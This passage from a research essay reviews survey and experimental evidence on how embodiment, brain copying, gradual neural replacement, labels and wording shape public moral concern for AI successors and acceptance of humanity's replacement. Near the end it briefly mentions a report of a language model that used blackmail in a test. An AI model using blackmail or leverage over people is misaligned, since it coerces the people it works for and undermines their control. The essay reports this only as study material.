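The link between having a body and receiving moral concern is less clear for real products. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 US participants short descriptions and photographs of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much moral concern it deserved. The researchers averaged the two ratings into a score for "moral patiency", the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. The four highest-scoring AIs all had bodies: Jennie, a robot puppy made for companionship; Sophia, a humanoid that gives speeches; Spot, a four-legged industrial robot; and a self-driving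 Tesla. But the lowest-scoring AI, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, also has a body. Jennie scored 36 and the Roomba 18, with ChatGPT and the other chatbots in between.

A body is therefore not enough, and a human shape isn't necessary. These AIs also differ in purpose, price and fame, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of the body as the conjoint experiment can. The ratings were all low, with every AI scoring below an ant. They also separate kinds of moral standing that a survey might confuse. The Tesla scored 55 on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, which was the highest of the AIs, while Jennie scored highest on moral patiency. People might likewise see a successor as responsible for its acts but not as a being whose interests count.

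### Eeriness and the threat to being special

Making a robot more human-like can also make people like it less. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but are repelled by robots that are almost human. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes one common explanation, that a human face leads us to expect human movement, so mechanical movement violates our expectations. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner offered another explanation in 2012, that a human-like robot is unsettling because it reminds people of the human capacity to feel, which they don't think the robot has. If Gray and Wegner are right, emotional expression, which raised moral consideration for AIs by 22 points in the conjoint experiment, could also make AIs creepy.

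Finding a robot eerie doesn't seem to stop people from being concerned about it, though. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people a video of someone abusing a spider-like robot, a plain two-legged robot or a more human-like one. Participants found the two-legged robot the most uncanny, but its abuse made them about as angry as abuse of the human-like one (4.2 and 4.1, against 3.0 for the spider). The experiment has serious weaknesses. The abuse varied along with the body, since a person breaks off the spider's legs, people kick the two-legged robot over, and people shove and taunt the human-like one. The paper also calls this third robot humanoid in some places and four-legged in others. And much of the anger was about the abusers' character, which is not the same as concern for the robot. Still, the results show that people can find a robot eerie and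 dislike seeing it hurt.

A different worry is that human-like robots make humans less special. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, took this idea from research showing that people want their own group to be distinct and feel threatened when another group becomes too similar. They showed participants photographs of mechanical robots with no human features, humanoids with a human body plan but a visibly mechanical surface, and androids, which copy the human body. Participants expected androids to do the most damage to humans and human identity, followed by humanoids and then mechanical robots. Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors, such as a meat-eater who claims to be a vegetarian. Real members of a group tend to judge impostors harshly.

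Müller and colleagues repeated the test with 55 students, most of them women of about 19, who rated all three types on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Mechanical robot | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the human–machine distinction | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Damage to humans and their identity | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Most of the increase comes between the humanoid and the android. In a second study of 60 students, the robots' appearance accounted for the threat to distinctiveness, while the feelings students attributed to them did not. The samples are small and the participants young, but the pattern matches Ferrari's. It also suggests a problem with the conjoint experiment, where a "human-like physical body" could mean either a metal humanoid or an android. Some of Ladak's participants may have imagined a machine that hardly threatened them, and others one that looked just like a person.

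The label also affects judgments, even when the body stays the same. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed participants the same photograph of a person but told some of them that it showed an advanced robot. Expected comfort with meeting the individual was 7.0 out of 10 for the person and 5.7 for the supposed robot. Real present-day robots, which do not look fully human, scored 4.3. In a similar experiment, people attributed almost as little consciousness and soul to a robot that looked exactly like a human as to an ordinary robot.

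### Why concern and acceptance can move apart

A human-like body may therefore make people care more about a successor while making them less willing to be replaced by it. Similarly, a family might be horrified to see anyone hurt a stranger who looks exactly like their son, but even more horrified to find the stranger living in their son's room.

Two findings hint that both reactions can occur together. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then saw a humanoid robot. Those who heard that robots could be conscious felt more comfortable about shopping where such a robot worked (5.1 against 3.9 out of 10), but also thought that it blurred the line between humans and machines more (5.1 against 4.1). Each participant then directed a dollar to one of two groups, which the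 researchers described as advancing human-like robots or working to prevent them. Half of those who heard the case for robot minds supported development, compared with 40 percent of the others, but with a sample this size the difference could easily be due to chance. IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, a news article on Nijssen's work, reports that adults tended to favor saving a robot that looked human, but that its human appearance made them distrust it when their own lives were at stake.

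Replacement puts everyone's place at stake. A simple way to state the problem is to let *c* stand for the moral consideration that respondents give the successor and *t* for the threat they feel from its likeness to us. If both matter to the verdict, a change of body alters acceptance by

change in acceptance = *a* × (change in *c*) − *b* × (change in *t*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights that respondents give to each. The experiments suggest that a more human body raises both *c* and *t*, but they provide no estimate of *a* or *b*. The weight *a* could even be zero, for people who think it very wrong to hurt a robot and see no reason in that to leave it the planet. Different weights lead to different predictions.

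| What drives the verdict | Expected acceptance of replacement |
|---|---|
| Moral consideration | Lowest for a program without a body, higher for a machine-like robot, highest for an android |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | Slightly lower for a metal humanoid than for a machine-like robot, much lower for an android |
| Eeriness | Lowest for an almost-human robot, higher again for a perfect likeness |
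| Consideration and threat together | Highest for a metal humanoid, if consideration rises steadily and threat jumps only at the android |
| None of these | The same for every body |

These predictions are untested, since none of the experiments above asked about replacement. Telling the predictions apart requires more than a robot and a program, because a study with only those two could find equal acceptance of both and miss a peak or dip between them. A robot that looks exactly like a human would be especially useful to include, because eeriness should fade at that point while the threat to human distinctiveness should be greatest.

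The threat may not apply to replacement. Ferrari's and Müller's participants judged robots that would live among people, and one of Müller's statements was that the robot "could damage relations between people". A world without people has no such relations, and nobody for an android to impersonate. But an impostor that takes over the whole group's name and history might seem worse than one that only joins the group. Ladak and colleagues' explanation from group loyalty points to the opposite effect. If respondents count a human-like successor as one of us, its likeness becomes a reason to accept it, as it is for Lavazza and Vilaça, who want humanity's heirs to copy particular people. Respondents' judgments may therefore depend on whether they place the successor inside the human group or just outside it, and a study can ask them directly.

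People may also give less moral consideration when it becomes inconvenient. De Freitas and colleagues told 519 people about robots that no one could tell from humans. Some also read that the robots work in radioactive mines and die there early. These participants gave the robots less moral concern than the others did (35 versus 51 out of 100) and thought them less able to understand that they were being harmed. The researchers conclude that people deny minds to beings they want to use. People who dread being replaced would have at least as strong a motive to deny that their replacement has a mind. If they did, a human-like body might raise moral consideration less than it did in the conjoint experiment.

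### Choosing the picture, the voice and the figure

If a survey describes a robot only in words, respondents may imagine anything from a metal humanoid to an android, and the researcher won't know which. A photograph removes that doubt but introduces a particular face, pose and background. The most tempting design, a photograph for the robot and a paragraph for the program, is probably the worst, because any difference in responses could come from having a picture at all. Either every successor should have an image, even if the program's is only a rack of servers, or none should. Researchers can run both versions to measure how much the format matters.

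The choice of photograph may matter little if the photographs are neutral. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues picked each image at random from three neutral, stock-style photos, and the choice made almost no difference to the ratings. But their three Roomba images all showed the same product. Images of three different androids could vary much more, which is one reason Ferrari used three robots of each type and Müller used four.

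Studies of successors should treat the face separately from the rest of the body. Ferrari's humanoids and androids each appeared in one photograph of the face and one of the body, while the mechanical robots had no face. The results can't show whether the perceived threat came from the face, the skin or the upright posture. A study of successors could include both a human-shaped robot with a blank head and a program that appears as a face on a screen. Replika, a commercial chatbot included in the 2025 ratings, has a virtual human-like body, and respondents told only that a successor has "no physical body" may still picture something similar.

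Researchers can easily vary voice by accident. If a robot introduces itself in a video while a program is described in text, the study compares speech with writing as well as a body with none. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that synthetic speech gives people a stronger impression of personhood than text does, even when they know the speaker is artificial. It also cites an experiment by Voorveld and co-workers (2025) in which spoken answers were more persuasive than the same answers in writing. None of the experiments on moral consideration described here varied voice on its own, so we can only guess how it affects concern for a successor. A study can separate the effects of voice and body by testing both the robot and the program with and without speech. It is also safer not to have any successor read out the scenario, because it would then be arguing its own case.

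Any human-like figure has an apparent age, sex and ethnicity, and none of these has a neutral option. De Freitas and colleagues used a photograph of a woman in two of their experiments, and one of Ferrari's androids was a likeness of the novelist Philip K. Dick. Age may be the most important of the three. Some of Yang's participants thought of a small child being bullied, and the highest-scoring AI in the 2025 ratings was a puppy. A childlike robot might therefore attract protective feelings that have little to do with whether its kind should replace humans. Adult figures are the sensible default, and using several, of both sexes and varied ethnic appearance, takes little more work than using one.

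The hardest choice is how many figures to show. Succession is about a population, but nearly every result in this section comes from people judging one robot, or two side by side. A single robot looking into the camera invites respondents to think about an individual who could be hurt. A thousand identical robots in rows look like an army, while a crowd with different faces, shopping or sitting in a park, looks like a society. All three pictures could illustrate the same sentence about billions of robots living after us. A researcher can keep that sentence and the robots' activity fixed, show one robot to some respondents and a group with different faces to others, and see whether their judgments differ.

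## Describing the successor as software, a copied brain or a changed human

"No physical body" fits many possible successors, some of which would once have been people. Suppose respondents read about software that talks on a screen exactly like Ruth, a retired bus driver. It could be a chatbot that learned her manner from her letters, or a simulated person whom engineers designed to resemble her. It could also be a copy of Ruth's brain running on a computer while Ruth is still alive, or Ruth herself after surgeons replaced her neurons with chips one at a time.

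| Successor | Where its mind comes from | Could the human original still be alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-like program | Training on text and other data | There is no original |
| Simulated person | A design for a human-like mind | There is no original |
| Exact copy of a brain | A scan of one person's brain | Yes, unless the scan destroys the brain |
| Gradually changed human | One person's brain, replaced piece by piece | Only as the changed person |

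Researchers call an exact copy a whole brain emulation. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts by Lucius Caviola and Brad Saad, describes it as a computer system that mimics the causal workings of a brain in enough detail. *Replication Ethics* (2017) raises several doubts about such copies: we may not know which features of a brain have to be copied, a copy that behaves correctly may not be conscious, and a conscious copy may not be the same person as the original. A survey respondent could accept any of these doubts and reject the others, so some will take "a computer copy of a human brain" to mean a living person and others an unconscious imitation.

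The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey considered computer simulations of brains more likely to be conscious in principle than machine-learning systems. But they thought the first conscious system was more likely to be a machine-learning one, Caviola said in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a podcast interview. A researcher would therefore describe a machine-learning system to depict the most likely software successor, but a brain simulation to depict the most plausibly conscious one.

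### An AI colleague called Emma

The most thorough test of these differences is *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a preprint by Ali Ladak and Caviola. It reports five preregistered experiments, one main and four supplementary, with 3,455 participants in total. Participants imagined meeting future AIs that were indistinguishable from humans, but on average they still attributed only about as much consciousness to the most advanced ones as to an ant.

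In the main experiment, as Caviola described it to PRISM, more than 1,000 Americans imagined living in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a one-hour video call. Emma was warm and a little shy at first, then talked about her life and dreams. Participants learned only afterwards that she was an AI designed to look, behave and express feelings as a human would. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma had "real feelings", and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human.

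Each participant read one of six versions, chosen at random. The first five build on one another, so a participant who read that Emma was a copied brain also read about the experts and the friendship.

| Version | What is new in it | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like AI | The video call described above | Slightly above ChatGPT |
| Expert agreement | Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers all agree that Emma is conscious | Between ChatGPT and the ant |
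| Emotional bond | Daily contact for a year leads to a strong bond | A little higher, still below the ant |
| Copied brain | Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain, down to each neuron and synapse | Very slightly below the ant |
| Physical body | Emma has a robotic body with human-like skin and hair | Level with the ant |
| Gradual change | Emma is a childhood friend whose neurons surgeons replaced with chips | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

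*Caviola put the ant at "maybe 45" and ChatGPT at "maybe 10". The human scored close to 100 and the chimpanzee a little lower.*

Describing a system as a brain copy affects ratings of its consciousness less than many philosophers would expect. Caviola points out that someone who thinks consciousness depends only on how a system works should rate an exact copy as just as conscious as a human. Most participants evidently do not think this, or did not believe that the copy was exact. Researchers who depict successors as copied human brains therefore can't assume that respondents will imagine them as conscious.

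Because each version builds on the previous one, the experiment doesn't show what a copied brain would add on its own. Participants in the fourth version already knew that every expert considered Emma conscious. If they had read about the copied brain without the experts, it might have mattered more, since it would have been their only reason to believe in her feelings, or less, since nobody would have vouched for it. The experiment also doesn't show what a body would add on its own, because the body, which added little here, was introduced last.

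Gradual change had the largest effect, and this result matters most for a study of successors. But the last version of Emma differs from the one before it in several ways. She used to be human and keeps her memories and her biological body, with only the brain replaced. She chose the operation herself, and she has been a friend since childhood rather than a colleague of one year. Any of these differences could have raised the rating, so it would be wrong to credit the whole increase to her having once been human.

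In the vignette, Emma also confirms at every step of the operation that she still feels the same, which may persuade participants more than it should. The chips do exactly what the neurons did, so Emma would give the same answer whether or not she still felt anything. One respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible later revival, noticed the same problem with emulations. A faithful copy of someone who looked forward to being uploaded will say that it is pleased with the result, because otherwise it would not be a faithful copy.

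### What the ratings do and don't measure

Other research seems to contradict this skepticism. The psychologist Clara Colombatto found that 67 percent of Americans attribute some consciousness to large language models, and she told the University of Waterloo that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Caviola sees no conflict, because on a scale from 0 to 100, a person who is only slightly unsure about ChatGPT will pick a number above zero and count as attributing some consciousness to it. The same person may rate an ant far higher. A study that asks about successors' feelings should therefore include a few familiar beings for comparison, because a score of 10 or 45 is hard to interpret on its own.

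People may also be reluctant to harm a program even when they give it a low rating. Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis had Americans play a game with a version of ChatGPT that said it was conscious and could suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could earn five extra cents by pressing a button marked as harming it, and the program then begged them to stop. Most participants rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet they pressed the button only about 1.4 times on average. Some explained that they did not want to be the kind of person who would do it. When the researchers told another group that the replies had been written in advance, the reluctance disappeared. Participants seem to have needed a sense that somebody was there to respond, even if they doubted that it could feel.

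It is unclear whether such reluctance would affect judgments about replacement. A respondent who judges a future full of software isn't pressing a button, and nobody is pleading with them. But a vignette that includes a conversation with a successor may prompt the same reluctance.

All these ratings also concern imagined encounters, and people are poor at predicting how they will feel about a technology they have never used. Caviola accepts that views could shift quickly once people form real bonds with such systems. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which descriptions change people's judgments today than of what people will believe in 2100.

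### How an average hides a divided public

The average ratings also hide wide disagreement about the more advanced AIs, which many of Ladak and Caviola's participants rated very low and many others rated very high. Caviola warns that this disagreement is easy to overlook, and worries that it points to a future in which society splits over AI.

The figures below are invented. They show how 100 people in each of two populations might rate a successor's feelings.

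| Rating | United public | Divided public |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 people | 45 people |
| 25 | 20 people | 5 people |
| 45 | 60 people | 0 people |
| 65 | 20 people | 5 people |
| 85 | 0 people | 45 people |
| **Average** | **45** | **45** |

Both averages equal the ant's, but in the divided public nobody rates the successor the same as an ant. Nearly half think it feels almost nothing, and nearly half think it feels almost as much as humans do.

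This matters even more when a study compares depictions. Suppose people accept replacement if they rate the successor's feelings at 60 or more, and a warmer description raises everyone's rating by 15 points. The average then rises from 45 to 60 in both publics. Acceptance jumps from 20 to 80 percent in the united public, where most people were just below 60, but stays at 50 percent in the divided public, where hardly anyone was near it. A researcher who looked only at the averages would report the same effect in both and miss that the description reversed the majority in the united public.

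Researchers can avoid this by publishing the full distribution of answers for each depiction, or at least the shares of very low and very high ratings. For verdicts on replacement, they should report both the average score and how many people consider it acceptable under each depiction.

### When a chatbot argued for digital humans

An earlier study shows how much such ratings can change. In 2024, Allen and Caviola asked 400 Americans, recruited through Prolific, to imagine "digital humans", computer simulations of human beings that include both body and brain. The description said that digital humans could suffer and enjoy themselves exactly as biological humans do. Participants compared digital humans and chimpanzees with a typical human on scales from 0 to 100.

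| Rating before the conversation | Chimpanzee | Digital human |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 57 | 77 |
| Capacity to suffer | 87 | 54 |
| Badness of harming one | 84 | 44 |

Many participants did not accept what they had been told about suffering, since otherwise digital humans would have scored 100 for capacity to suffer. Their doubts seem to explain much of the low concern. A ten-point increase in the score for capacity to suffer was associated with a 6.5-point increase in the score for badness of harm, compared with only 1.2 points for the same increase in intelligence. But doubt about suffering may not explain all of the low concern. Chimpanzees scored almost as high on harm as on suffering, while digital humans scored ten points lower on harm than on suffering, so some people may have cared less about harm to digital humans because they were digital.

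Ratings of how bad it is to harm a digital human also varied widely. Their standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 36 points, compared with 22 for harming a chimpanzee. If answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation would be about 29. In the invented populations above, it is 13 for the united public and 38 for the divided one, so real opinion about digital humans in 2024 looked much more like the divided public.

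Each participant then had a four-round conversation with GPT-4o, a now outdated language model. With half of them, the model argued that harming a digital human is as bad as harming a biological one. With the other half, it made the same case for chimpanzees. Among those who discussed digital humans, ratings of how bad it is to harm one rose from 44 to 57, and ratings of their capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64. Among those who discussed chimpanzees, ratings of how bad it is to harm one rose from 84 to 88, but these had less room to rise.

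Participants may have changed their answers partly out of politeness. After the researchers' chatbot had argued at length for one view, they saw their old answers and could revise them. Allen and Caviola think it very likely that this pressure explains part of the shift. They compared each group with the group that had discussed the other being, which removes the effect of answering twice but not the effect of knowing which view the chatbot had argued for. They planned to check a month later whether the new views lasted.

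Still, the result contrasts with the experiments on human extinction, in which arguments for giving prevention more weight hardly changed people's priorities. People may have firmer views on extinction than on digital humans, whom most have never thought about. GPT-4o could also answer each participant's own objections, most of which were about whether digital humans can suffer.

The practical danger in a replacement survey is explaining the successors unevenly. A vignette about a humanoid robot may need two sentences, while one about copied brains seems to need three paragraphs on why software could have feelings. Those paragraphs would have some of the same effect on respondents as GPT-4o did. Researchers should give each successor an explanation of similar length and tone, or test the effect of the explanation separately from that of the successor.

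### What people think of mind uploading

People have judged uploading, which means moving or copying a human mind to a computer, in several surveys. These surveys are the closest available evidence of what the public thinks about humans becoming software, though none describes a world in which everyone has been uploaded.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59 percent of US adults oppose uploading human minds to computers. Pauketat and colleagues run the AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey series. One of their two uploading questions asked people to place themselves between a favorable and an unfavorable view. The favorable view was that uploaded humans could live longer, use fewer resources and improve the world. The unfavorable view included the objections that "we are no longer truly human", that uploading would change how we want to live,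 and that it would distract us from the real world. Someone who chose the unfavorable end may have thought that uploading ends our humanity, or only that it is a waste of time.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt that a human origin makes successors more welcome. Support for a global ban was 71 percent for AI-enhanced humans, 72 percent for robot-human hybrids and 70 percent for sentience in AI. If people strongly preferred changed humans to new machines, we might expect less support for banning changed humans. But all three statements favored a ban, and some people agree with whatever they read. Elsewhere in the survey, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development, yet 37 percent opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead, for a total of 108 percent.

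Moral judgments of a single upload are milder. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 people read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy them to a computer, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of his action was 4.6 among people who believe nothing survives death, 4.2 among the unsure and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4. People who felt that their own lives matter in the grand scheme of things approved somewhat less.

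Where an uploaded mind ends up may make little difference to whether people approve of the upload. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), told 160 visitors to a Finnish library that a scientist had uploaded himself to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Approval did not differ significantly between the four versions. With only about 40 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result fits the idea that when people read about one person moving into a new form, they care more about the transfer than the destination. If so, whether a survey depicts a robot or a program may matter less for successors who used to be human than for machines built from scratch.

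In a second experiment, with 221 visitors, the scientist's heart either stopped or kept beating after his brain activity had ceased. This made no significant difference to approval either. The researchers conclude that people see uploading as a way to extend life rather than as a death, partly because those who feared death more tended to approve of uploading more. Their other argument, that people who condemn suicide also approved more, is weaker. They describe the scale they used as one on which high scores mean approval of suicide, which would reverse the result.

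Stories can apparently make mind uploading more appealing, although the evidence is indirect. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* used a website about two fictional uploaded characters to help participants connect with the subject. It found that favorable views had increased over the last few years, and that more people would upload if their body were dying. Part of the increase may come from the characters being likable. The dying body also matters because it makes uploading a way to avoid death. Most people who would upload when dying might still object if everyone healthy were expected to do the same.

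### Has humanity ended?

Over a century, every living person could gradually exchange their neurons for chips, as Emma did, and then move into data centers together. They would still remember their childhoods and stay married. Torres would say that our species had died out. Someone who counts suitable descendants as humanity would say that humanity had only changed, so if they called this future acceptable, they would not be accepting replacement by AI.

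A researcher therefore has to decide whether to include such futures. If the study is about machines built from scratch, the vignette should rule the others out, for instance with the sentence "None of these beings was ever a human or a copy of one." Otherwise a respondent who has seen a film about mind uploading may imagine a successor copied from a human mind.

A study meant to test continuity with humans should describe successors that differ only in their history. It could describe two futures containing the same kind of software, equally happy and capable. In one, engineers wrote the software from scratch, and in the other, living humans gradually became it. The successors who were once human would still differ in having human memories. A third version could therefore give newly built minds copies of those memories, to show whether respondents value the memories themselves or the fact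 that the successors are the people who first had them.

Copying raises a problem that gradual change does not, because the originals may still be alive. Laakasuo and colleagues had the scientist's body die partly to keep readers from imagining two copies of the same mind. Designers of a replacement survey have to specify what happened to billions of originals. If scanning killed them, some respondents will see mass killing, while others will think that people survived as copies. If the originals lived out their lives and died childless while their copies continued, many respondents may feel that the humans still died. Some supporters of emulation even hold that each additional copy immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting it would be a death.

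A digital population's connection to humans may also weaken over time. The first generation in the data centers would remember having bodies, but a thousand years later most of the population might be software that had never been human. A question about "humans who have gradually become digital" could refer to either group. The vignette should state whether the original people are still there and whether new minds have joined them.

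Respondents may disagree about what counts as the end of humanity even when the vignette is carefully written, so researchers should ask them. After respondents give their verdict, researchers can ask "In this future, has humanity come to an end?", with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as answers, followed by an open-ended question about who is living in that world. Asking before the verdict would make everyone think about a definition they might not otherwise have considered.

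Whether respondents think humanity has ended can change how a survey result should be reported. Suppose 100 people read about the gradual change and 70 call the resulting future acceptable. Of the 60 who say humanity has not ended, 54 find that future acceptable, compared with only 16 of the other 40. Reporting that 70 percent accept replacement would be badly wrong, because most of the 70 did not think any replacement had taken place.

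The random assignment supports a comparison between everyone who read one version and everyone who read the other. It does not support comparing only those 40 people, of whom 40 percent accept, with everyone who read about a program built from scratch, because the 40 are not a random group. They think humanity can end even when everyone's memories survive, and they may be unusually attached to biological life. Researchers should report answers about whether humanity has ended alongside the full comparison, to help explain it, but should not use them to decide whose verdicts count.

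## Abstract descriptions, labels and stated capacities

A researcher could write only that "advanced AI" takes humanity's place, without specifying a robot, a program or a copied brain. Respondents will then judge whatever the words bring to mind, such as a chatbot or a killer robot from a film. The wording is therefore less neutral than it looks, even though it adds no face, voice or personal history.

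The result is then an average over pictures that the researcher never sees. Suppose that replacement is acceptable to 40 percent of people who picture a chatbot and 20 percent of people who picture a film robot. If a share *p* of respondents picture the robot,

acceptance = 20*p* + 40(1 − *p*) percent.

Suppose a survey asks about replacement by "AI" without describing it, and every respondent pictures either a chatbot or a robot. Replacement is acceptable to 40 percent of those who picture a chatbot and 20 percent of those who picture a robot. When half of respondents picture the robot, overall acceptance is 30 percent. If a popular film then raises that share to 80 percent, acceptance falls to 24 percent, even though people's opinions of chatbots and robots haven't changed. A team that repeated the survey every year would report growing opposition to replacement.

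Abstract wording suits some studies. A team that wants to know how people react to the phrase "advanced AI" in a headline should use that phrase alone. But it would be a mistake to report the answers as views about a particular kind of successor.

### What people picture

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked people what "artificial intelligence" and similar terms meant to them and had them name an example. The paper does not report their answers, and other evidence about what such terms bring to mind is less direct.

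In the AIMS survey, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked one representative US sample in 2023 about the minds of current AIs in general, and another about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On scales from 0 to 100, respondents rated AIs in general at 67 for thinking analytically and 37 for experiencing emotions, and language models at 58 and 33. People who read "AI" therefore seem to picture something with slightly more of a mind than a chatbot. The survey's definition may have encouraged this, since it gave robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs as examples.

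In one of the 2023 surveys, Pauketat and colleagues left "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" undefined because they wanted reactions to the terms alone. Excluding people who answered "never", the median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Researchers usually take AGI to be roughly as capable as a human and superintelligence to be far more capable, so many respondents probably had something else in mind. A vignette that calls the successor "AGI" may therefore make people think of something much closer to today's technology than its author intended.

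Films may well supply some of the pictures, but these needn't be frightening. In the same survey, people who thought reality was coming to match science fiction saw slightly more risk in AI, but also trusted it more and felt more positive about it. These are correlations, and they don't show which films or machines people had in mind.

### Different names for the same system

Langer and colleagues tested whether the name alone changes what people think of a system. In the first of two experiments, they gave each of 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, one of ten terms and no other information. The terms included "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". Participants rated how clearly they could picture the thing, how human-like it was and how far humans could control it, among other properties.

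The term affected all of these ratings. It accounted for 36 percent of the variation in how tangible the system seemed, and 14 percent each for human-likeness and controllability. People found "artificial intelligence" harder to picture than "robot" or "computer" but easier than "algorithm". They also considered it more human-like than most of the other terms, and thought humans could control a robot better than an artificial intelligence. In a vignette about succession, that difference in control could matter as much as the robot's body, since many people's objection to being replaced is that humanity would have lost control.

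The labels made no significant difference when participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with humans makes people think of every system as "not a human". If they are right, labels may matter less in questions about replacement, which also compare the successor with humans.

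In the second experiment, 622 participants each read that a manager or one of six kinds of system had either assigned an employee a maintenance job or evaluated his performance. They then rated the decision.

| Rating | Effect of the term, compared with "artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|
| Trust | Higher for "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model" |
| Fairness | Higher for "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" |
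| Procedural justice (seven questions, for example on bias) | No significant effect |

No term for the system got the best ratings on every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favorable ratings for evaluating an employee but the least favorable for assigning work. The choice of term could also change a study's conclusion. Min Kyung Lee had earlier found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. Langer's team got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms, including Lee's "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager.

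These experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer people had used an AI that could hold a conversation. "Artificial intelligence" may well have different associations today, so the ranking of the terms is less useful than the finding that they differed.

People also respond differently to more specific names for AI. Anthis and colleagues asked how much moral concern people should show for 11 types of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest at 3.4, followed by human-like companion robots at 3.3. "Complex language algorithms" scored 2.9 and video game characters 2.5. Respondents judged from these short names alone. The high score for digital brain copies contrasts with the low ratings of Emma's feelings, though the two questions measure different things.

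### What a definition adds

Researchers can reduce respondents' guessing by saying what the successor is like. In AIMS, people gave much more sympathetic answers when the statements were about "sentient" AIs, which the survey defined as AIs that have positive and negative experiences.

| Statement | Agree, all AIs | Agree, sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| They deserve respect | 56% | 71% |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46% | 65% |
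| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 30% | 45% |
| They should have legal rights | 27% | 38% |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53% | 56% |

*Shortened statements from two AIMS surveys in 2023.*

The word "sentient" may not explain all of the difference between the two columns, because they come from separate surveys and the one about all AIs concentrated on risk and safety. Both surveys also asked, in the same words, about a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Support was 69.5 percent in the survey about risk and 61.5 percent in the other. The surrounding questions, the later date or chance can evidently shift an answer by eight points, about half the size of the larger gaps in the table.

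In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used a broader definition. In May 2024 they asked 825 US adults about AI with subjective experience, defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". Their examples included seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that such AI already existed and a 60 percent chance that it would exist by 2100.

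In AIMS, by contrast, 19 percent said that some existing AIs were sentient. The two results are closer than they look, because a minority of firm believers may not affect a median, and the average in Dreksler's survey was 16 percent. The definition could still matter. Dreksler and colleagues warn that emphasizing pleasure or pain may make people more skeptical that AI could have experiences. Respondents may therefore be more likely to doubt that successors "suffer" than that they "see and hear".

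The two surveys do seem to disagree on bans. Only 31 percent of Dreksler's respondents wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience, and 41 percent opposed one. Part of the gap comes from the response scale, since AIMS had no neutral midpoint and its percentages leave out people without an opinion. Among Dreksler's respondents who took a side, support was 43 percent, still well below the AIMS figures. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the definition, the year, the sample or the wording of the ban. Dreksler's respondents were more favorable to restraint by developers, with 41 percent agreeing that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31 percent disagreeing.

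### Human-like language and plain language

Each of these comparisons changed what respondents were judging. A researcher can also describe the same machine in different styles, writing that it "thinks about the problem" or "processes the problem". Critics worry that the first style misleads the public.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes people's views of it. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products, so that each article had a human-like and a plain version with the same content. For example, what nobody fully understands about models is how they "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like wording and "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain wording.

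Participants read seven or eight pages in one of the versions and answered questions before and after. A fifth group read warnings about AI, including an article on AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears and a report of a model that used blackmail in a test. After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the warnings.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there isn't one. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which measure how well each of two hypotheses predicts the data:

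Bayes factor for no effect = (probability of the data if style has no effect) / (probability of the data if it has one).

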